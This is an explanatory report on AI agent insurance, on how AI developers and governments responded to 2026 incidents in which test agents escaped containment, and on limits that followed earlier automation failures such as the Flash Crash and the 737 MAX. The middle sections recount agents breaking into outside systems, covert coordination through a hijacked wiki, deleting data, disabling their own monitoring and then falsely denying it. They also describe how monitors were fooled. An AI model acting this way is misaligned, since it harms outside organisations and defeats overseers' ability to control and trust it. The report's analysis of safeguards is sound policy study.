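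If insurers adopted these ideas, they would be paying companies to limit autonomy. The start-up Harbor comes closest to offering such a product. It plans to monitor every agent a client runs, block bad actions before they happen, and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Harbor raised $10 million to fill the gap in coverage left by exclusions. There is no sign that a particular loss prompted Harbor's plan, Armilla's cover or AIUC-1.

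Cyber insurers, by contrast, responded to actual incidents in 2026, after several developers disclosed that their agents had attacked outside companies. The attacks caused no reported damage. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found that most insurers were clarifying how their existing wording applied to AI instead of excluding AI. Some were discussing narrower exclusions, including one for when an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision. Companies would then have to pay for some of the losses from delegating too much to their agents.

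Insurance can also lead companies to delegate more. Trout and colleagues want insurance to help businesses adopt AI, and cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they feared errors. Being insured would remove some of that caution. This is reasonable if the insurer makes sure the agent is safe enough for its job, but a cheap policy with no safety check would encourage companies to delegate too much.

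### Has anyone claimed for an agent's mistake?

No paid or disputed insurance claim over an AI agent's actions seems to have become public. Some may exist, because insurers and clients can settle privately. In July 2026, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes told Insurance Journal there had been no leading court case on the new exclusions.

A company's existing policy may also not clearly cover damage caused by its AI agent. Most cyber policies are designed around a security event, such as unauthorised access. But an agent can do damage with access its owner deliberately gave it, as Claims Journal explains. Ropes & Gray's *Old Policies for New Technology* similarly describes false output from a chatbot as an operational error rather than a cyberattack. Policies that cover mistakes in technology services fit better, but the law firm warns that insurers are adding exclusions to those too.

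Surveys suggest that companies are losing money to AI failures, whether or not they claim for it on their insurance. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi cite a survey by the accounting firm EY and a consortium named after AIUC's standard, in which 64% of companies with at least $1 billion in revenue reported losing more than $1 million to AI failures in 2025. The figure isn't limited to agents, and AIUC benefits when companies worry about such losses. A loss of $1 million is at most 0.1% of revenue for these companies, which may not be enough to change how they use AI.

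### What happened in cyber insurance

Cyber insurance has a much longer record. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, many insurers inspected their clients' security. *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024) reports that AIG gave a 25% discount to customers who passed an outside audit. But high profits attracted more insurers. Between about 2007 and 2017, they competed with low prices and broad cover, and companies bought from whichever insurer had the shortest questionnaire and demanded the fewest safeguards. The conditions in effect failed the test that use should not simply move to a looser product, since companies moved to looser insurers.

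Ransomware, in which attackers lock a victim's data and demand payment, then caused heavy losses. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and Wolff write that insurers doubled or tripled many clients' premiums after claims surged in 2019 and 2020. Insurers also became stricter about safeguards such as multi-factor login, which requires proof of identity besides a password.

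The following totals are calculated from Woods and Wolff's figures for the 12 insurers with complete data for 2018 to 2022. The loss ratio is the cost of claims divided by premiums.

| Year | Premiums | Estimated cost of claims | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $1.4 billion | $0.5 billion | 33% |
| 2019 | $1.6 billion | $0.6 billion | 38% |
| 2020 | $2.0 billion | $1.4 billion | 73% |
| 2021 | $3.0 billion | $2.1 billion | 70% |
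| 2022 | $3.9 billion | $2.1 billion | 53% |

The insurers' finances improved in 2022 because premiums rose by about 30% while the cost of claims barely changed. The new safeguards may have stopped that cost from rising further, but attackers may also have become less active, or insurers may have covered a smaller part of each loss. The totals don't show which of these happened.

Researchers disagree about how much insurers improved security. In *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance*, Woods argues that ransomware ended the advantage of lax insurers and made room for ones that can judge risk and encourage better security. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) are much more sceptical. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, they argue that most insurers still set prices by a company's revenue and industry, so better security does little to lower its premium. Insurers mostly ask about safeguards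 in questionnaires, and a company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor login even if it forgot to turn it on for some old accounts.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor login standard in the 2010s. That date is hard to reconcile with Woods and Wolff's history, in which insurers had little influence on clients' pre-breach security for most of that decade. Insurers imposed stricter demands later, in response to ransomware losses.

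Woods and Wolff's figures end in 2022, so it is less clear how well this limit held when prices fell again. Trout and colleagues still described multi-factor login as an agreed minimum in July 2026, so the requirement has probably lasted for years, at least on paper. Enforcement is more doubtful. Schwarcz and Wolff wrote in late 2025 that many insurers still used questionnaires for fear that more thorough checks would drive clients to competitors. Trout and colleagues also warn that competition weakens insurers' ability to demand safeguards when prices are low. Most policies come up for renewal every year, so clients can regularly look for a less demanding insurer.

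### What carries over to AI

AI insurers also have little data. Companies rarely have to disclose AI failures, and past losses are a poor guide to future ones when models change every few months. Even an insurer that pays a claim may not learn which safeguards failed. Schwarcz and Wolff report that the lawyers who oversee investigations of cyberattacks sometimes don't want investigators to record such failures, because an opponent could use the record in court.

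Insurers have done better where losses were easier to compare. Trout and colleagues describe how malpractice insurers and American anaesthetists pooled records of closed claims to find out which practices prevented deaths. Doctors who adopted those practices paid 15% to 25% less in premiums. Anaesthesia deaths fell from one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, and experts widely consider the project a major reason. Schwarcz and Wolff expect driverless cars to be relatively easy to insure for a similar reason, since crashes are visible and can be numerous enough to study, but an AI agent's mistake inside a company is much easier to hide.

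Many AI failures are easier for insurers to assess than cyberattacks because they are accidents, whereas attackers adapt to each new defence. An insurer can test how often an agent makes a certain mistake before agreeing to cover it, rather than wait for years of claims. But the result may no longer hold once the company changes the model, the agent's permissions or its task.

Failures that hit many clients at once are a problem in both fields. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, and each has a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about ten losses, or $10 million in total. If the clients all use the same model and fail only when a shared defect hits them all, the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion. The average cost is the same, but the second case could bankrupt the insurer. The concern is realistic because Anthropic,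 OpenAI and Google supply over 80% of the market for models that businesses build into their own systems.

Trout and colleagues therefore recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by a failure of the underlying model. A company cannot repair that model, but it can limit the damage by restricting what its agent may do. To apply the exclusion, an insurer would need to know whether the model or the company's settings caused the loss, which is often impossible without detailed logs. The insurer might then require clients to keep such logs, and could also use them to check whether promised approval steps were switched on.

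## What followed when AI developers' own agents broke into outside systems in 2026?

In 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered other organisations' computers during tests. OpenAI and Anthropic restricted the agents they used in their own labs within weeks. Over the next few months, both also gave more freedom to the agents they sell. Governments asked questions and announced plans, but by early December there was no public sign that any of them had imposed a new binding limit on AI agents because of the break-ins.

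### The debate over warning shots

Governments rarely restrict a profitable technology because of a forecast, and the worst dangers of AI are forecasts. This has long been a problem for people who want strict rules for AI. Many of them hoped that a warning shot would help, because politicians would then only have to respond to something that had already happened.

It now looks less likely that an AI catastrophe would come without warning. Models have turned out to be excellent at some tasks and poor at others, so a model may well try something dangerous before it can do it unnoticed. Others had expected no warning because an AI system capable of causing a catastrophe might behave well until it was sure to succeed.

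Sceptics doubt that a warning would do much good. Those who first report an accident may blame it on an outage or a wrong setting. Engineers fix that problem, and most people have lost interest by the time investigators find a deeper cause. If similar accidents follow, each causes less alarm than the last. Even people who agree that AI was to blame may conclude that they need more of it, for example to defend their computers against other people's agents.

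Nuclear accidents suggest when a disaster leads to strong rules. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, governments agreed on two treaties on nuclear accidents within five months. Fallout had reached several countries, and its source was clear. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts to draft the treaties, and its members included countries from both sides of the Cold War. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania seven years earlier released very little radiation and led to major reforms in the United States but no treaty.

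By analogy, an AI incident should have the most effect if the harm is visible and affects more than one country, and if people agree that AI caused it. It also helps if a remedy and an institution that can impose it are ready beforehand, and if politicians stand to gain by acting.

### The incidents

The most serious incident came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from internal security tests and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents obtained some private data and took control of part of OpenAI's own research network.

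Other cases then became public. An OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not hear of it until September. OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German wiki and used it as a message board. By 16 October the company had published 19 cases of misconduct by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

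OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search its records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, and in August it found a fourth, from January. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company, downloaded its users' data and deleted records.

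The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's tests. Meta confirmed a similar incident, which CNN covered in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

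These incidents met some of the conditions for a strong response. The developers confirmed that their models were responsible, which left little room for argument about the cause, and the harm crossed borders. But few members of the public would have noticed it. Australia's prime minister called the Medicare breach "completely unacceptable" but said its direct effects were minor.

### Did people dismiss the incidents as bugs?

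At first, OpenAI's staff did roughly what the sceptics had predicted. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but on-call staff let the test continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents caused an outage. The security team closed one route the agents had used, rebuilt the affected service and let the tests resume. The people leading that response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. The agents broke into Hugging Face within days.

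OpenAI's view changed after the break-in. It called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and admitted that some early signals should have triggered a response sooner.

Anthropic also changed its view of its incidents. On 30 July it described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude's written reasoning kept referring to the internet as a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September, after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and edited the evidence in front of it. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue and were reckless in pursuing their tasks.

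In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, published by the security company Sophos, McKerchar wrote that the Hugging Face breach was mainly a failure of containment, and that Anthropic's first disclosure held the same lessons. This is partly right, since Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly cut off from the internet.

Both explanations can be true at once, as Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, shows with a simple model. At each attempt, the chance that an agent escapes its limits is

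*e* = *a* × *b*,

where *a* is the chance that it tries something outside its permitted scope and *b* is the chance that its surroundings let the attempt succeed. The agent may also stop safely, with chance *g*. If its task has no permitted solution and nobody intervenes, the agent eventually either escapes or stops, and the chance that it escapes is *e*/(*e* + *g*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a* and *b* are both 10%, so that *e* is 1%, and that *g* is also 1%. The agent then has a 50% chance of eventually escaping. Making its surroundings twice as secure lowers that chance to 33%. Training the agent to give up more readily, so that *g* rises to 9%, instead lowers it from 50% to 10%.

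OpenAI's data suggest that the agents' failure to give up was important. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test behind the Hugging Face incident. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Bouke also examined 22 published reports of agents exceeding their limits between January 2025 and September 2026. In 20 of them, the agent's environment allowed the harmful action, so stronger barriers would have helped in nearly every case. In 13, the agent carried on when it should have stopped. Stronger barriers also count as a tighter limit on autonomy, whereas teaching an agent to stop when a task is impossible is closer to a bug fix.

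### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed in their labs

Both companies paused some testing and some reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward for success. They added barriers and monitoring before they resumed. The table draws on their accounts from August and September 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Two-week pause for the latest models intended for release; largest planned run still on hold on 26 August | Pause of several weeks for riskier tasks; most training under way again by 31 August |
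| Test environments | Stronger isolation and less internet access | Stronger isolation, with no internet access by default in cybersecurity tests |
| Monitoring | Compulsory whenever its most capable models use tools in training or tests | Automatic check that blocks an escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person |
| Model behaviour | More training to stop at impossible tasks and distrust unauthorised instructions | New tests before release for the faults behind the incidents |

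OpenAI's monitoring rule is one of the most substantial changes. The company already monitored many of its riskiest activities, but not the tests that led to the break-in. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Under the new procedure, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts have 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity, whereas in June the staff on call let a suspicious test continue.

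The monitoring also uses a lot of computing power, which gives OpenAI a constant reason to cut back on it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the amount at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use.

It is hard to say how much of OpenAI's caution came from the break-in, because the company also attributed its training pause to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be able to carry out extremely dangerous cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Astra played no part in the Hugging Face incident, so OpenAI might have slowed down even if its agents had never escaped.

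The delay to Astra was also fairly short. OpenAI announced the delay on 7 August, and a version of Astra was available to the public by November, when Mowshowitz reviewed it in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. OpenAI may have used the time to make the model safer, in which case releasing it was consistent with the purpose of the delay.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) warned that nothing guaranteed either company would give itself enough time in future, and listed several safety leaders who had recently left OpenAI. According to an AI-generated summary on the OECD's incident monitor, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), OpenAI also dissolved the team that monitored catastrophic risks and gave its duties to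 other groups. People with a strong interest in enforcing OpenAI's rules have left or moved, though this does not prove that the company weakened those rules.

Anthropic had been taking precautions well before its incidents. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that in February the company discarded three days of a model's training after seeing signs that the model was learning to cheat. In April it stopped changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them as faulty. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. This counts against the claim that developers take precautions only after harm.

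But the earlier work had largely missed tests run by outside partners, and all four incidents happened in tests built by one such partner. Anthropic mostly reviewed a sample of those runs afterwards. Under new rules, partners must state what is off limits, check that a task is solvable, and watch the test as it runs. Anthropic introduced these rules only after a model had done harm. The incidents therefore led to more caution about partner-run tests, where there had been too little.

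Anthropic also learned from a competitor, which companies that use agents have often failed to do. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to start its search and to strengthen its test environments against a kind of escape that its own models had not managed.

### Disclosure and outside checks

OpenAI began to publish more cases partly because outsiders had exposed one. After reports about the German wiki appeared, OpenAI said its disclosure practices needed to expand (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Reuters had reported that OpenAI's leaders knew about the case weeks earlier and said nothing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of the US Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one said the company had refused to answer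 (Fortune, 2026).

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports. A month later the number of reports had reached 19. Much of the increase came from OpenAI publishing older cases, so the increase does not show that its agents were behaving worse.

Disclosure can help outsiders find out whether a limit on an agent still exists, though it does not itself limit the agent. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, independently investigated the Hugging Face incident and published a report. Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR access to transcripts and employees for a similar inquiry. It has also begun to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders with much the same access as employees. If the evaluators stay, they could see whether Anthropic quietly removes a safeguard.

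The new limits have already run into a problem. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that on 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. Monitoring is a much weaker limit if the agent can switch it off, so a lasting version would have to be beyond the agent's control.

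### Customers' agents gained more freedom

The restrictions on test agents mostly did not extend to products. Anthropic says its new rules for testing partners do not apply to customers who use models with the usual safeguards. Anthropic also switched Claude Code from approval prompts to an automated check weeks after it disclosed its first three incidents.

OpenAI also kept working on its products while some of its training was paused, Fortune (2026) reported in August. In September it launched personal agents called Dots, which can use any accounts the user connects to browse the web, send email and make purchases without waiting for a request. On 2 December it opened them to $20-a-month subscribers, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

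There is a reasonable case for treating products differently from the models in these tests, because the companies had removed many of the models' safeguards to find out what the models could do. OpenAI later found that its ordinary ChatGPT setup could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding computer systems in the same kind of test. Anthropic found that the cyberattack filters it ships would have blocked its three main incidents.

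Claude Code's automated check would have blocked only two of those three incidents. A separate monitor that reads the model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Claude Code's check avoids this mistake because it never sees the reasoning. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic's newer models still took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

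OpenAI has also given businesses that build on its models an extra safeguard, described in its *Misalignment monitoring*. The system looks for agents misreading their instructions when they handle sensitive data or make destructive changes. It can stop a conversation, but it does not pause each action for review, so some harm could be done before it steps in. OpenAI advises developers to keep human approval for actions with serious consequences.

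Overall, customers' agents could probably do more without approval in December than before the break-ins. The incidents may still have affected products, since without them OpenAI might have launched Dots sooner or with fewer safeguards.

### Governments had more plans than rules

The European Commission has the strongest powers to act. Under the AI Act, it can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers. The law predates the break-ins, so these powers are not a response to them, but because of the law an institution was ready when the incidents came to light.

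The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the German wiki. By mid-October it had reportedly asked both OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies as early as that month.

An investigation could lead to a binding order, but it might fail because the law exempts research. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the tests in which the agents escaped, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the law is weakest where developers run their newest models with the fewest safeguards.

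Australia had a more direct reason to act because an agent had breached one of its government's portals. In November, Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the government was planning tougher measures. These measures will restrict agents only if they become law or a regulator orders them.

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the declaration sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and signatories that ignore the declaration risk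 embarrassment at most.

According to Bouke, the United Nations' scientific panel on AI treated the Hugging Face incident as an early warning of loss of human control and called for incident reporting like that in aviation and medicine. The United States and China have separately taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Both measures would spread information about future incidents, but neither restricts what an agent may do.

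The aftermath was much closer to that of Three Mile Island than to that of Chernobyl. The break-ins did little visible harm, and AI has no equivalent of the nuclear agency that drafted two treaties in 1986. Developers could also address the problem by isolating their tests properly, which was easier than making new law. Governments may have seen less need for binding rules because the companies had already announced their own.

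### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a huge collection of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei explains that Anthropic wanted better security for the model and better evidence that it would behave as intended. He also writes that no safety or security incident, or credible fear of one, had caused the delay.

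Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a much smaller effect. Its response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the 42 days. A low figure is plausible because Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research and other developers have not stopped. Lifland welcomes Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

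Amodei announced other limits at the same time. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research into more capable AI. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this wildly inadequate. In Häggström's illustration of six model generations, the waits would total only 84 days.

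If Amodei's explanation is complete, Anthropic delayed training out of foresight, giving up time in a close race before the next model had done any harm. That would count against the claim that caution comes only after harm. Anthropic's precautions in February and April make this more believable, but in February it also weakened an earlier commitment to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control.

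The delay may also reflect concern that had built up over the year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) writes that he had become convinced over the previous few months that AI companies must slow down, partly because of how quickly AI had been advancing since the summer. The break-ins happened during those same months, and Anthropic wrote in its September assessment that it supported a slower pace partly because models are difficult to test reliably. An incident can raise a company's standards without causing any particular delay.

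Not all of that concern came from harm. In July, a group of 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow AI development deliberately. Their statement is about the risk that AI will soon automate AI research, and it does not mention break-ins.

The delay may also show neither foresight nor accumulated concern. Anthropic may have needed more time to prepare for practical reasons, and outsiders cannot check when training would otherwise have begun. Anthropic also benefits from being known as careful. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that responsible practices help the company recruit staff and put pressure on its competitors to copy it. These benefits do not make the delay insincere, but Anthropic could have had reasons for it other than fear of an accident.

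Accumulated concern best fits the timing of the delay, but the evidence is too thin for the delay to support either claim about caution. Unlike the other measures, the delay postpones a new model and does not reduce the permissions of agents already in use.

### What is too recent to judge

None of the developers' changes had been in force for a year by December 2026. OpenAI's and Anthropic's measures cannot pass that one-year test before the summer of 2027. Both companies will probably have trained and released several more models by then, and they could keep or relax the rules with each one.

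Some evidence should arrive sooner. Anthropic's delayed training is due to start in January, which will show whether six weeks was enough to meet its higher standard or the company extended the delay. The European Commission will have to decide whether the research exemption protects the tests, and Australia will have to turn its plans into specific duties.

OpenAI's next very large training run would be the most informative test of its response, because that is when its limits on agents would be most expensive to keep. The limits will have held if the company still monitors every agent that uses tools, which takes about a fifth of the computing power involved, and if staff still stop a run when they cannot explain an alert.

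## How long did limits last after earlier automation disasters?

The limits that developers adopted after the 2026 break-ins are only months old, but some limits on older automated systems have lasted many years. American stock exchanges still enforce price limits they introduced after a crash in 2010. The Boeing 737 MAX still flies with restrictions on the software that contributed to two crashes, although official supervision of Boeing has been less dependable.

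### The Flash Crash and price limits

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share indices already down more than 4% fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. TraderPlanet reproduces these figures from the official report. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices over 60% away from what the securities had been worth moments earlier.

An investment firm had used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts on a share index, worth over $4 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the algorithm sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. A large sale usually has little effect on the price when volume is high. But that afternoon, fast traders were passing the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume and made the algorithm sell faster into a falling market. The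 Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates American futures markets. One of its members, Chilton (2010), stressed in *Crash Cart* that there was no single culprit, since bad news from Europe had already made buyers scarce.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, approved automatic trading pauses for individual shares that moved by 10% or more in five minutes. Exchanges could start using the pauses as early as 11 June, only five weeks after the crash, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Approves Circuit Breaker Revamp*.

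In April 2013 exchanges began to replace these pauses with price bands, which prevent trades at extreme prices. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes how a computer averages a share's price over the previous five minutes and sets a limit on either side, usually 5% for large companies and 10% for smaller ones. If a large company's share has averaged $25, nobody can trade it below $23.75 or above $26.25. When the best offer to buy reaches the upper limit, or the best offer to sell reaches the lower one, traders have 15 seconds to accept or cancel that offer. If they do neither, trading in the share stops for five minutes, which gives people time to work out whether the price change is real.

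The bands began as a pilot, which the SEC extended six times before making the bands permanent in April 2019, almost nine years after the crash. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) cites evidence that they reduced extreme temporary price swings and the number of trades that exchanges had to cancel. But one study found that smaller companies' stocks had more trading pauses and more cancelled trades than under the previous system. The SEC thought a flaw in how the bands set some opening prices could explain that result, and exchanges had since corrected the flaw.

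Later trouble led exchanges to improve the bands instead of dropping them. On 24 August 2015, a turbulent day, some shares were paused repeatedly because trading kept resuming at inaccurate prices. Since November 2017, trading in a paused share has resumed only after its main exchange holds an auction to find a new price. The 2019 order also narrowed the bands for the first 15 minutes of the day, even though past data suggested this could quadruple the number of times shares hit them.

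In 2025 the bands caused 10,763 pauses, 22.5% more than in 2024. The number of shares traded rose by 44.6%, according to Cboe's *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review* (2026), so pauses fell by about 15% relative to trading volume. The higher number of pauses therefore does not mean the bands had become stricter.

Exchanges have won permission to trade for 23 hours a day and are now extending the bands to overnight trading from 6 December 2026, this time without waiting for a crash. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets wider limits for the night, generally 20%, and leaves out the automatic pauses.

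### Knight Capital and checks before a trade

The SEC proposed another important limit in January 2010, more than three months before the Flash Crash. Some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identity, without checking them first. Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chairman, compared this to lending your car to a friend who has no licence. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) proposed to end the practice.

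The SEC (2010) adopted the final rule that November. It requires a broker's computers to check each order before it reaches an exchange and block any that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit or that look like mistakes. With few exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself and cannot rely on a customer's promise to have its own. The crash may have helped the rule pass, but the SEC had proposed it before the crash.

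Brokers originally had until 14 July 2011 to comply, according to Cadwalader's *The SEC Publishes Final Rule Regulating Access to Securities Markets*. The trading firm Knight Capital was subject to the rule but still lacked the required checks when its software failed a year later, on 1 August 2012. The software that sent Knight's orders to exchanges contained an unused function that a code change had broken in 2005. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code incorrectly, and some orders set off the old function, which no longer detected when an order was complete and kept sending more. Knight sent over 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 for its customers, and it lost more than $460 million.

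The SEC (2013) found that Knight had no adequate check comparing the orders leaving its system with those coming in. Before the market opened, another system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Knight had also reacted too narrowly to earlier incidents, without looking hard enough for their root causes.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case under the rule, less than 3% of what the mistake had cost. The Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013) reports that Knight's shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, and that a rival that had helped to rescue it merged with it the following year. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the market punishes companies with poorly controlled automation, though it did so too late to protect Knight's shareholders.

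Knight's loss also contributed to a rule for exchanges and other central trading systems. They had followed a voluntary programme for more than two decades, and in 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had recommended making it compulsory. The SEC acted on this only after a series of failures, including the one at Knight and Facebook's botched stock-market debut. Its *Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity* (2014) required these organisations to test their systems, report and correct failures, and have an annual review.

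The rule left out most brokers, even though Knight was a broker, as a summary on the legal site Mondaq notes. The SEC proposed adding the largest brokers in 2023 but later dropped the idea, as Proskauer's *SEC Withdraws Fourteen Rule Proposals* reports. The CFTC, which regulates futures, proposed risk controls for automated traders in 2015 but also withdrew the proposal, in *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020).

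| Limit | Origin | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses for single shares | Flash Crash | Price bands replaced them from 2013 |
| Price bands | Flash Crash | Permanent since 2019 |
| Checks before a trade | Proposed before the Flash Crash | Still in force in 2026 |
| System rules for exchanges | Voluntary programme, then several failures | Compulsory since 2015; plan to add large brokers withdrawn |
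| Controls on automated futures trading | Proposed in 2015 | Withdrawn in 2020 |

The rule requiring checks before a trade has survived into a period of deregulation, though the checks have not had a recent public test as severe as Knight's. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026) describes SEC plans to repeal other stock-market rules and only adjust this one to match.

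### Did automated trading shrink?

Automated trading did not shrink under these limits, and in futures markets it grew. Haynes and Roberts (2019), in *Automated Trading in Futures Markets*, compared two periods of two years, the first ending in October 2016 and the second in October 2018. The automated share of trading rose in every major group of products:

| Product group | 2014–16 | 2016–18 |
|---|---|---|
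| Metals | 54.1% | 67.6% |
| Energy | 57.5% | 66.5% |
| Agriculture | 48.5% | 55.5% |
| Interest rates | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| Share indices | 71.6% | 73.7% |
| Currencies | 82.7% | 84.4% |

Another study by the futures regulator (CFTC, 2019) found that automatically placed orders became more common in every commodity market between 2013 and 2018, but that the volatility of daily closing prices did not follow the same trend. Growing automation therefore did not obviously make these markets more volatile.

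These figures are little help in judging the effect of the stock-market rules, because the SEC's price bands do not apply to futures. The data for shares are less complete. In 2010 the SEC cited an estimate that high-frequency trading, the fastest kind of automated trading, made up more than half of American share volume. WatersTechnology's *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results* later put it at just over half. The TRADE's *Beyond the Data* cites estimates of 60% to 73% from around 2022, but these cover all algorithmic trading, a broader category. None of these figures suggests that people went back to trading by hand.

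Price bands restrict what a trading program can do during a sudden price swing, but leave it free to trade all day at ordinary prices. They were never meant to reduce automated trading, and may even have encouraged it, since an investor has less to fear from a runaway program when the exchange will refuse its worst trades. The bands easily meet the criteria of enforceability and duration, but nobody can say whether automated trading is less common than it would have been without the crash.

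### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had a new automatic system, MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The system relied on one sensor at a time, and on this flight that sensor gave false readings, so MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

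The MAX kept flying after the crash. Nine days later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, ordered airlines to add flight-manual instructions for recognising the problem and switching off the motor that MCAS controlled. While Boeing worked on new software, safety depended on pilots diagnosing the fault correctly within seconds, amid several misleading alarms.

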